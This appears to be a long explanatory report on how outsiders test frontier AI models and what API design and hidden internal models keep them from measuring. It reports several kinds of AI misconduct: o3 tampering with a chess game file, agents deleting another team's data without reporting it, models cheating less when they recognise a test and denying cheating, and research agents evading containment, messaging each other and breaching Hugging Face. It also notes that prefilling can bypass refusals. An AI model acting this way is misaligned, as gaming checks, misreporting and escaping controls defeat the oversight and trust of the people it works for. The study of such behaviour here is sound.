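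Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the November figures for the two OpenAI models below, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) those for the others, from October:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
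| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Astra's 59 per cent is a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not of all the answers it gave. Only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy. For example, if a model knows 700 answers out of 1,000 and guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the rest, it gives 177 wrong answers, or about one in five of the answers it gives. A model that knows 500 and guesses wrongly on 11 per cent of the rest gives 55 wrong answers, or about one in ten. The first model is more useful to someone who can check the answers, and the second is more useful to someone who can't.

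The gap between OpenAI's and Google's models is too big to come from a few badly worded questions, and Artificial Analysis had cleaned up the question set just before these tests. But the effort settings differ, so the exact size of the gap is less certain. Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private but publishes a subset that it has adjusted to give similar results, so anyone can run a rough check.

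Artificial Analysis is not strictly unaffiliated, because in November it launched a different benchmark in partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models guess least on this one. It doesn't say in its article on the OpenAI results who paid for the tests. OpenAI's two models were on general sale, but Google had opened Carbon only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested it.

### Reasoning models that cheated at chess

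Most published work on how agents tend to behave concerns reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task without doing what the task was for. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, found an example using models available to any customer. It told each model to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for it, and let it type commands on the computer that ran the game. The model could play normally or tamper with the game. OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board.

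Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, gives the figures from the paper's August 2025 version. The older o1-preview tried to hack the game in about 44 of 123 runs (36 per cent). The o3 model hacked it in 88 per cent of its runs and never won a normal game.

The instructions may have encouraged the models to cheat, but they can't fully explain the cheating. Palisade asked the models to win, didn't ask them to play fairly, and gave them a game they could win only by cheating. A person given the same instructions might reasonably ask whether they were meant to edit the file. Palisade's best evidence that the instructions weren't the only cause is that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed them and played chess, and tried to hack the game only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

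The study is therefore good evidence that some reasoning models will cheat at an impossible task without anyone suggesting it, but it provides little evidence about their behavior in ordinary work, where most tasks are possible and the user usually cares how the agent does them.

### Gray Swan's test of ordinary tasks

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the reward-hacking test that Gray Swan built around ordinary tasks for its tracker. Each agent faces 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs every variant of a scenario five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and finished without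 reporting it.

The results in December 2026 covered 20 models:

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines these percentages as shares of runs, averaged over the 25 scenarios, though Faisal calls them percentages of scenarios. A model therefore scores 4 per cent if it cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheats in 4 per cent of runs in every scenario. In the first case, a business could avoid the problem by not using the model for one kind of task. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which help to tell the two cases apart.

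Small differences near the top may be due to chance. The 95 per cent range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, almost from Sol's score to that of the best Gemini 4 model. If Gray Swan had run each scenario only five times, for 125 runs in total, a model with a perfect record could still have had a true rate as high as 2.4 per cent. The total was probably higher, since 1.1 per cent isn't a whole number of runs out of 125. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

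Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private tests to AI developers and is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear in the tracker. OpenAI appointed one of Gray Swan's founders, Zico Kolter, to its board in 2024, and OpenAI's models came top. These ties are a good reason for someone without them to run a similar test, though they don't suggest that the figures are wrong. Gray Swan doesn't say on the tracker's front page what access it had. An ordinary API account would be enough for this kind of test, because the tester only has to set up the tasks and record what the agent does.

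### Why other tests give different rates

A model with a low score from Gray Swan can still strike users as dishonest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, warned of "various forms of reward hacking" in GPT-6.2 Astra ten days after its release (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). He thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. His impression and the 0.8 per cent figure can both be right, because an agent can write to please a grader without deleting anyone's files or tampering with a score.

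Agents also behave differently in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A customer who runs agents in teams could therefore see much more cheating than a test of single agents would predict.

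Testers also have to recognise cheating. A researcher at Goodhart Labs ran the group's own benchmark on Claude Fable 5.2 and thought at first that the automated graders were wrong to flag some runs. The researcher then looked more closely and found that the model had misstated the numbers its program used, in ways that changed what the solution did (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by planting known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect whether an agent used one. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes but can still miss cheats that nobody planned for.

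### What developers and their partners had reported

Testing before release had detected both tendencies. Besides the hallucination rates of 16 per cent for o1 and 33 per cent for o3, OpenAI's system card for o3 listed the two models' accuracy on the same questions, 47 and 59 per cent. If both measures are shares of all the questions, they can be converted to Artificial Analysis' definition. o1 gave wrong answers to 16 of every 53 questions it failed to answer correctly, or 30 per cent, and o3 to 33 of every 41, or 80 per cent. So o3 was correct more often than o1 but much less likely to decline a question it couldn't answer correctly, and anyone could have calculated this from the card on release day.

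The September 2024 card for o1 had likewise described something similar to the chess result. During a hacking exercise, the target failed to start, and the model found a misconfigured part of the test system and used it to get the answer. Five months later, Palisade went further by measuring how often models cheated and comparing several of them.

Cheating by agents was well documented by the time Gray Swan's tracker appeared. According to MIRI, METR had found Opus 4.6 trying to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at early versions of one set of programming tasks. In July 2026 AISI reported that all five frontier models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and reported that the model attacked forbidden targets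 more often than two earlier OpenAI models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI had turned off the classifiers meant to block such attacks, which a customer can't do.

Gray Swan added a common scale. Earlier reports used different tasks for different models, so readers could not use them to choose between Astra and Grok.

### A negative result that lasted four days

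In early November 2026, peralice published a post arguing that models often keep cheating even when it is obvious that someone is testing them. peralice took a task on which models cheat and added a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs without the line and 53 per cent with it. Four days after the post, the finding did not hold for a new model, Fable 5.2, whose rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the line was added.

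This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. peralice also tried only one change to the instructions, chosen as the most telling of those in the earlier post. Even so, the result raises a problem for every test described here. On the Goodhart Labs benchmark, which plants temptations for agents, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flaw that nobody had planted. peralice tentatively thinks it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

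If so, Fable 5.2 may behave better when it recognises a test. Gray Swan's 4.1 per cent would then understate the rate in everyday work, unless the model took all 25 scenarios to be real. Gray Swan could partly check this by rerunning the scenarios with peralice's extra line. A large drop in the rate would suggest that the model had taken at least some of the originals to be real. If the rate hardly changed, the model might have already recognised the originals as tests, or recognising a test might not affect its behaviour.

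## What API design stops outsiders from measuring

To find out whether Claude Fable 5.2 behaves better when it recognises a test, a tester might read the model's reasoning, or delete the sentence that gave the test away and see what the model does next. Anthropic's API doesn't allow the first and makes the second much harder. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record a series of such restrictions:

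| Date in 2026 | Model | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | Customers can't write the opening of the model's answer |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | Customers can't change temperature and similar settings, and the API omits reasoning text by default |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Customers can't switch reasoning off, and Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Customers with new accounts can't edit a conversation and keep the model's earlier reasoning |
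| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | The model's reasoning can be reused only in the account that produced it |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Both limits on reusing reasoning apply to all accounts |

OpenAI and Google have made several of the same choices.

### Log-probabilities and the cost of a 1 per cent behaviour

The most capable models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't return log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next word was. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can still get them from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna by turning reasoning off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow that. An undated API guide by mixaill76 lists OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, from o1 to GPT-5.2, as also rejecting requests for log-probabilities.

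Suppose a model should answer "no" to some request but says "yes" 1 per cent of the time. A tester who can only count answers has a 95 per cent margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true rate and n is the number of independent answers. Getting the margin down to 0.2 percentage points, so that the estimate falls between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent, takes about 9,500 requests. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If each request uses 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, including the reasoning, it costs 5.5 cents.

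| Method | Requests | Cost at Astra's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Count the answers | 9,500 | About $520 |
| Read the probability of "yes", with no reasoning beforehand | 1 | Half a cent |
| Read the probability of "yes" after the model has reasoned | About 100 to 9,500 | $5 to $520 |

The last two rows are hypothetical, since Astra doesn't return log-probabilities. The last row gives a range because a model may reason differently each time. After one line of reasoning, "yes" might have a probability of 0.5 per cent, and after another, 2 per cent, so the tester must average over many attempts. If these probabilities have a standard deviation of one percentage point, about 100 requests are enough. But if the reasoning always settles the answer, each probability will be close to 0 or 100 per cent, and reading it is no better than counting answers. Log-probabilities are therefore less useful for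 reasoning models than for older ones. They also help less with behaviours that no single word reveals, such as flattery.

Many researchers could afford $520 for one prompt. But Jones and colleagues' method for forecasting rare behaviour requires a separate estimate for every prompt. For 900 prompts, the same precision would cost about $470,000 by counting answers, or less than $5 with log-probabilities and no reasoning.

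Testers also use log-probabilities to measure calibration. A well-calibrated model, for example, correctly answers 70 per cent of the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 70 per cent. On a multiple-choice test, a tester with log-probabilities can get the probability of the chosen letter from one request per question. Without them, the tester has to put each question to the model many times or ask the model how confident it is, and its stated confidence may not match the probabilities it uses to choose an answer.

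Developers have good reason to withhold log-probabilities. Outsiders have used them to calculate the size of models and, in two cases, to recover the final layer. A competitor can also learn more from the full set of probabilities than from the one word the model picks.

### Temperature and other sampling settings

A model normally picks each token at random, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The temperature T controls how much the scores matter. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

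P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum covers all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only two options, with odds of 99 to 1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the odds become 9,801 to 1, and the rarer option almost disappears. At 2 they are about 10 to 1.

A low temperature makes a test easier to repeat because the model gives nearly the same answer each time. Answers can still differ at the lowest setting because, as Chauvin and colleagues explain, the model's scores for possible next tokens vary slightly depending on which other requests the server is processing and which chips it uses. A high temperature helps testers find rare behaviour. An option that the model would choose once in 10,000 tries at a temperature of 1 comes up about once in 100 at 2, so a tester needs about 300 requests instead of 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The tester can then calculate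 the original rate from the rate at the higher temperature. This arithmetic is exact only for a single choice between two tokens, and long answers at a high temperature tend to turn into nonsense.

Another setting, top_p, removes the least likely tokens before the model samples one. In May 2025 Anthropic lowered the default from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models. At 0.99, the model samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 99 per cent of the probability. A tester might therefore never see the 1 per cent "yes" in the earlier example, however many times they asked. Customers could restore the old value at the time, but they can't on models that reject non-default settings.

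Anthropic's API returns an error if a customer tries to change these settings on the affected models, while Google's can ignore the request. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says the model ignores custom values for temperature and top_p. The software developer Schmalbach points out in a blog post that an application can lose control of a setting while its requests remain valid. Ignoring the request is worse for research than returning an error, because someone who runs an old test script could report results "at temperature 0" that the model produced at its default temperature.

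Google's reason is answer quality. Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* says that the models reason best at the default temperature of 1, and that lower values can cause looping or worse answers, particularly in mathematics. For more predictable output, the *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends adjusting how much the model thinks or requiring a fixed answer format. Neither helps a tester find rare answers. Fixed settings do make outside researchers' results more likely to match what other customers get, and they prevent testers from hunting for the setting that produces the most alarming answer.

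### Writing the start of the answer

Some APIs have let customers write the start of an answer for the model to continue, which developers call prefilling. Testers used it to make a model reply to a multiple-choice question with just a letter. They could also supply the first step of a solution to see whether the model could finish it, or begin a bad answer to see whether the model corrected itself.

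Prefilling lets a customer write the start of a model's answer. Anthropic was still extending it to requests that use tools in January 2025, but left it out of Opus 4.6 a year later. Anthropic didn't explain the decision in its release notes. One likely reason is misuse, since an attacker could write the start of a harmful answer and so bypass the point where the model would normally refuse. Customers can now require answers in a fixed format, which is enough for multiple-choice tests but not for seeing how a model recovers from a bad start. Google also returns an error for Gemini 3.6 Flash if the last message in a request is the model's.

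### Reasoning that customers cannot see or switch off

Since releasing Claude 4 in May 2025, Anthropic has encrypted Claude's full reasoning and returned a summary with it. From Opus 4.7 on, customers get a readable summary only if they ask for one. OpenAI also hides the reasoning itself. A Japanese version of Google's guide to reasoning, *Gemini が考えています*, says that the API always returns an encrypted record but that the summary can be empty.

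Charnock and colleagues say that the original reasoning can help evaluators distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit on what a model can do. It can also help them investigate cheating. If an agent deletes another team's files, its reasoning may show whether it knew whose files they were, but a summary could leave that out. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, even the remarks an agent writes between actions come back empty by default on that model, so testers have to change a setting to record them.

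Written reasoning isn't fully reliable evidence, since some models invented clues in photographs. But it can give a tester ideas to check, such as whether the model suspected it was being tested.

Customers can't switch reasoning off in Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, or Fable 5 and its successors. They can request less reasoning effort, but they can't directly compare the same model's answers with and without reasoning. That comparison would show how much the model can do without writing out its steps, and therefore how much a monitor that reads those steps might miss. Always-on reasoning also adds to the cost of every request.

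Some changes have let testers see more. Since May 2026, Anthropic's API has reported how many tokens the model used for reasoning, so testers can measure the length of the reasoning but not its content. Anthropic's documentation also now explains a field that gives the subject of a blocked request, such as biology.

### Reasoning tied to one conversation and account

In a long conversation, the customer's software sends the earlier messages back to Anthropic with each new one, along with encrypted blocks of the model's reasoning. The API now checks whether anything before a block has changed. According to Anthropic's technical guide *Preserved thinking*, changing an instruction, tool or earlier message can make the request fail. The customer can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead, and the model then continues without that reasoning.

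Suppose an agent cheats after seeing a note that says "practice server". A tester might want to delete the note, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent still cheats. If the API also removes the agent's reasoning, the tester has changed two things at once. The tester could instead rerun the whole task without the note, but the agent may then take different steps from the beginning, so the tester needs many more runs to isolate the note's effect.

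Tying the model's reasoning to an account affects replication. If one research group publishes a transcript of a conversation with Fable 5.2, another group can send it to the model from its own account, but the API drops the original reasoning and still returns an answer. The second group could get a different result for that reason alone. The API can list the blocks it dropped, so careful researchers can detect the problem.

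Anthropic says in its help article *Preserved thinking* that it introduced these checks mainly to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's output. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print a block of its reasoning by editing the conversation before that block. Anthropic says that people who distill models on an industrial scale use thousands of fake accounts, and that the resulting models can gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards. It also wants to protect private information in the encrypted reasoning if someone shares or leaks a transcript.

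These are serious reasons, and Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. A company also can't easily exempt small users, since a campaign with thousands of accounts may look like thousands of small users. Honest researchers are still at a disadvantage because they can't show through an ordinary account that they aren't copying the model.

### Model names that stay the same while the service changes

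A test result applies to a particular version of a model, but a model's name doesn't always identify the version. The name "chat-latest" refers to a recent ChatGPT model, and OpenAI regularly switches it to a newer one. Since 8 October 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google, 2026). A tester who reruns an old script could therefore test the newer model without noticing. Anthropic returns an error for a retired model, which is less convenient for businesses but safer for research.

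The service that runs a model can also change while the model stays the same. On 25 September, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announced a fix for a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. The models had been released three days earlier, and their names did not change. OpenAI recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. Without the announcement, a tester who noticed the improvement might have attributed it to a new model. Snapshots with dates in their names are meant to prevent such confusion, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot of that model, with no date in its name.

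Log-probabilities can reveal changes that nobody announces. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Because these vary slightly between identical requests, they repeat the request and average the results for each token. They do the same at a later time and calculate

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) / k

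where a and b are the earlier and later averages for each of k tokens. If the averages for three tokens were −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 before and −0.6, −1.0 and −3.3 after, the differences would be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and S would be 0.2. To find out whether that could be chance, the researchers pool all the measurements, repeatedly divide them into two random groups and recalculate S. If a random division seldom gives a value as large as the real one, something has changed.

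The researchers monitored 189 commercial services and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. They set a high threshold, so they probably missed small changes. None of the 37 is confirmed. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply to questions about earlier suspected changes, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

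Its biggest drawback is that it needs log-probabilities. Only 23 per cent of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them. For the rest, testers have to compare answers, and the researchers tested two ways of doing so on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models:

| Method | Accuracy (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Cost of hourly checks for a year, GPT-4.1 prices |
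|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Scores on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer written answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two methods is small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in cost is very large. At GPT-6 Astra's launch prices, the algebra questions would cost about $1,140 a year and the written answers about $565, excluding reasoning tokens. The researchers also asked the algebra questions at a temperature of 0.1, which Astra doesn't allow. Scores would vary more at its default temperature, so a tester would need more questions to detect the same change.

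### Models that testers can no longer use

Outsiders can test a fixed snapshot only while the company keeps it available. OpenAI will retire its April 2025 o3 snapshot on 11 December 2026 and its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027. Ordinary customers will then be unable to repeat the tests in which o3 cheated at chess or worked out where photos from California were taken. They also won't be able to check whether these models had a fault discovered in a later one.

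OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule. It gave six months for o3, but its list shows only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Some customers may be able to keep using a retired model by asking the sales team for dedicated capacity, which they would have to buy.

Anthropic gives about two months' notice before retiring a model. It retired Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, less than 13 months after release. Researchers can request continued access to Opus 4 and several other retired models through Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. This works well for repeating old experiments if Anthropic accepts the request.

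Keeping an old model available ties up chips that could run a newer one, so companies have reason to retire it. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, lasting access to the same model lets outsiders repeat a developer's tests and makes it harder for the developer to publish only its best runs.

### Limits on requests, data and accounts

Companies limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time. OpenAI's limit depends on the customer's usage tier, which rises as the customer buys more credit, so a new tester may have to spread 9,500 requests over a longer period. Anthropic raised many of its limits in June 2026 and lowered none.

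Fable 5.2 costs 20 per cent less per token than Fable 5.1. But since Opus 4.7, Anthropic has divided text into tokens in a new way that produces roughly 30 per cent more tokens for the same text. At the same price per token, a test costs about 30 per cent more than on earlier models. ChatGPT subscribers on eligible plans can claim up to $500 a month in API credits, which would almost cover the 9,500 requests to Astra.

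Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days unless it expressly agrees otherwise. This can also rule out some studies. A hospital, for example, may not let researchers send patient records on those terms.

Identity checks mostly affect specialised models. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass its verification, and OpenAI requires approval for its cybersecurity and biology models. Testers who want to remain anonymous can't use these models. Testers with ordinary accounts can also lose data to automatic monitoring. OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour during some agent tasks and may stop a conversation for review. If it stops the runs in which the agent starts to misbehave, the remaining data will make the model look better than it is. Testers should report how many runs were cut short instead of leaving them out.

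### Interfaces for researchers

Charnock and colleagues recommend structured access, in which approved researchers use an interface with more features than the public one. It could provide log-probabilities, more control over sampling or some access to the model's internal states, while the parameters stay on the company's servers. To reduce the risk of leaks, the company could issue accounts that expire, give each researcher only the features a study needs, and record what the researcher does. Charnock and colleagues also discuss secure enclaves, which protect both the model and the tester's data, but note that these require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

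Giving useful features to a few hundred known researchers, but not to thousands of anonymous accounts, would address much of the concern about copying. A researcher could still leak something by accident or on purpose, and supervising the access would take staff time. The company would also decide who gets in, and it might prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it.

The access available in 2026 is much more limited. In its notes, Anthropic offers researchers continued access to retired models but doesn't mention log-probabilities or unencrypted reasoning. Any customer can get log-probabilities from some of OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 models with reasoning off, though the results may not apply to Astra. Researchers who join a programme with its own rules are no longer strictly unaffiliated. To see a model's internals and stay independent of its developer, researchers have to use an open-weight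 model, and the best of those were about three months behind the leading closed models in December.

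## Models the public never sees, and capabilities hidden by safeguards

Even a generous research interface covers only the models that a company chooses to offer. Developers also have models that outsiders can't use at all, and others whose abilities outsiders see only through filters. There are four kinds:

- Intermediate checkpoints are versions saved partway through training. An AI agent can do damage during training, even if later training corrects its behaviour before release.
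- Helpful-only versions follow instructions without refusing. An employee could misuse one, and tests of the public version reveal little about what it would help with.
- Internal models work only inside the company, often on the code and systems for training the next model. If one of them tampered with safety research, no customer would see it.
- Restricted models go only to approved customers. They may be able to carry out cyberattacks that safeguards block in the public version.

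A single model can be kept from the public in several ways. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and Anthropic then released it only to selected organisations. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version in a trial of how much AI helps people with virology protocols. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) give these details in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* and note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. They expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since competitors could use them too. If so, outsiders would be testing models further behind the best ones.

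Researchers don't agree on what counts as an internal model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), "internal deployment" means the use of AI systems within the companies that develop them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define it by the work the model does, such as AI research, safety testing or maintaining core systems. Their definition includes models that are also on sale. A customer can test such a model, but not with the permissions it has inside the company, where it might behave differently.

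The law gives the public only limited information about these models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and the European Code of Practice asks signatories to report how they have used each model. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what developers should disclose or make public about these models.

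### The two versions of o3

OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and released a model of that name the following April. In the demonstration, o3 solved just over 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, while models such as GPT-4 solved less than 2 per cent (Fortune, 2025). On 18 April 2025, two days after the release, Epoch AI published its own score for o3 of about 10 per cent (TechRepublic, *OpenAI's o3*).

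The two tests differed in at least three ways. OpenAI told ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, and that customers could not get as much computing power per problem as the preview had used. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) also gives both versions' scores on its puzzles. The third difference is the set of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says OpenAI might have used an earlier, smaller version of FrontierMath, or better software for running the model.

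| | o3 preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Text only | Also reads images, and tuned for chat and other products |
| Computing power per problem | Up to a level never sold to customers | Ordinary settings |
| FrontierMath problems | Possibly the 180 in the November 2024 version | 290 |
| FrontierMath score | Just over 25% | About 10% |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 76% with low computing power, 88% with high | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium |

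The change in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. The released model solved 10 per cent of the 290 problems, or 29. If the larger set includes the original 180, and all 29 were among them, the model would still have solved only 16 per cent of the original set.

The ARC scores also suggest that the preview was stronger, but OpenAI said the preview's training had included 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The released model was not directly trained on the puzzles. ARC Prize also couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of computing power. At high effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, and these were probably the easier ones.

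The 25 per cent figure may well have been accurate for the model that OpenAI demonstrated, but customers could never check it. It also calls for caution because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In June 2026 Epoch AI also corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Where the answer key was wrong, a correct solution would have counted as a failure, so both scores may be too low.

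In September 2026, on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first reported a score of 5.5 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a cybersecurity test, then raised it to 11.5 per cent. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy for Sol, and that it was looking into changing the figure back.

### Meta's entry on a public leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta submitted a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" to LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena. The site shows people two anonymous answers to their question and ranks models by which answers they prefer. The entry did well, but Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick. After questions from users, LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added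 the released version, which came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before releasing Llama 4. The site let some companies test several variants and withdraw scores they didn't like, which can inflate a result even if no variant is better than the others. If 27 equally good models each get a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high.

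Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported in January 2026. Outsiders could compare the two versions of Maverick because the entry's name hinted at the difference and Meta had published the released model's parameters. With a closed model, they would have to rely on the company to say whether it had entered the version it sells.

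### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a research model it had never meant to release was responsible for most of the attack. The model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. Both were running with reduced safeguards.

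Each task in the test asked an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck got round the controls meant to keep them apart and off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test would mark their answers. They obtained some private data, but OpenAI says that none of this improved their scores.

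OpenAI's account shows how slowly people worked out what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 11 July | Agents start breaking into Hugging Face's systems |
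| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The public therefore first learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which knew that AI agents had done it but not which model they used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, outsiders might never have heard what they did. OpenAI also changed its description of the main model, calling it a "pre-release" model in July and an internal model that it had never planned to release in August.

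Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave some warning. The UK AI Security Institute found that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of its cybersecurity runs, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. A customer might have noticed the same tendency, but couldn't have tested the research model or watched OpenAI run thousands of agents on shared systems with reduced safeguards.

When OpenAI went back over the training records, it also found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Only people with access to those records or to the checkpoints could have seen this warning sign.

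### Tests that measure the filter

Safeguards can also hide what a generally available model can do, which is known as masking. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic says Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also have the same capabilities. A customer who gets a poor result from Fable on a hacking test may therefore learn very little about Mythos.

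Safeguards can hinder defenders as well as testers. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models, but their safeguards interfered. Axios reports that the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how the filters work for customers of its API. When a safety classifier blocks a request, the API returns a refusal and usually names one of five categories:

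| Category | What it covers | Legitimate research it can block |
|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | Help with malware or with exploiting software flaws | Defensive security work |
| "bio" | Help with biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Beneficial life-science research |
| "frontier_llm" | Help with developing competing AI models | Ordinary machine-learning research |
| "reasoning_extraction" | Requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in its answer | Studies of how the model reaches its answers |
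| "general_harms" | Other areas of the usage policy | Harmless work in those areas |

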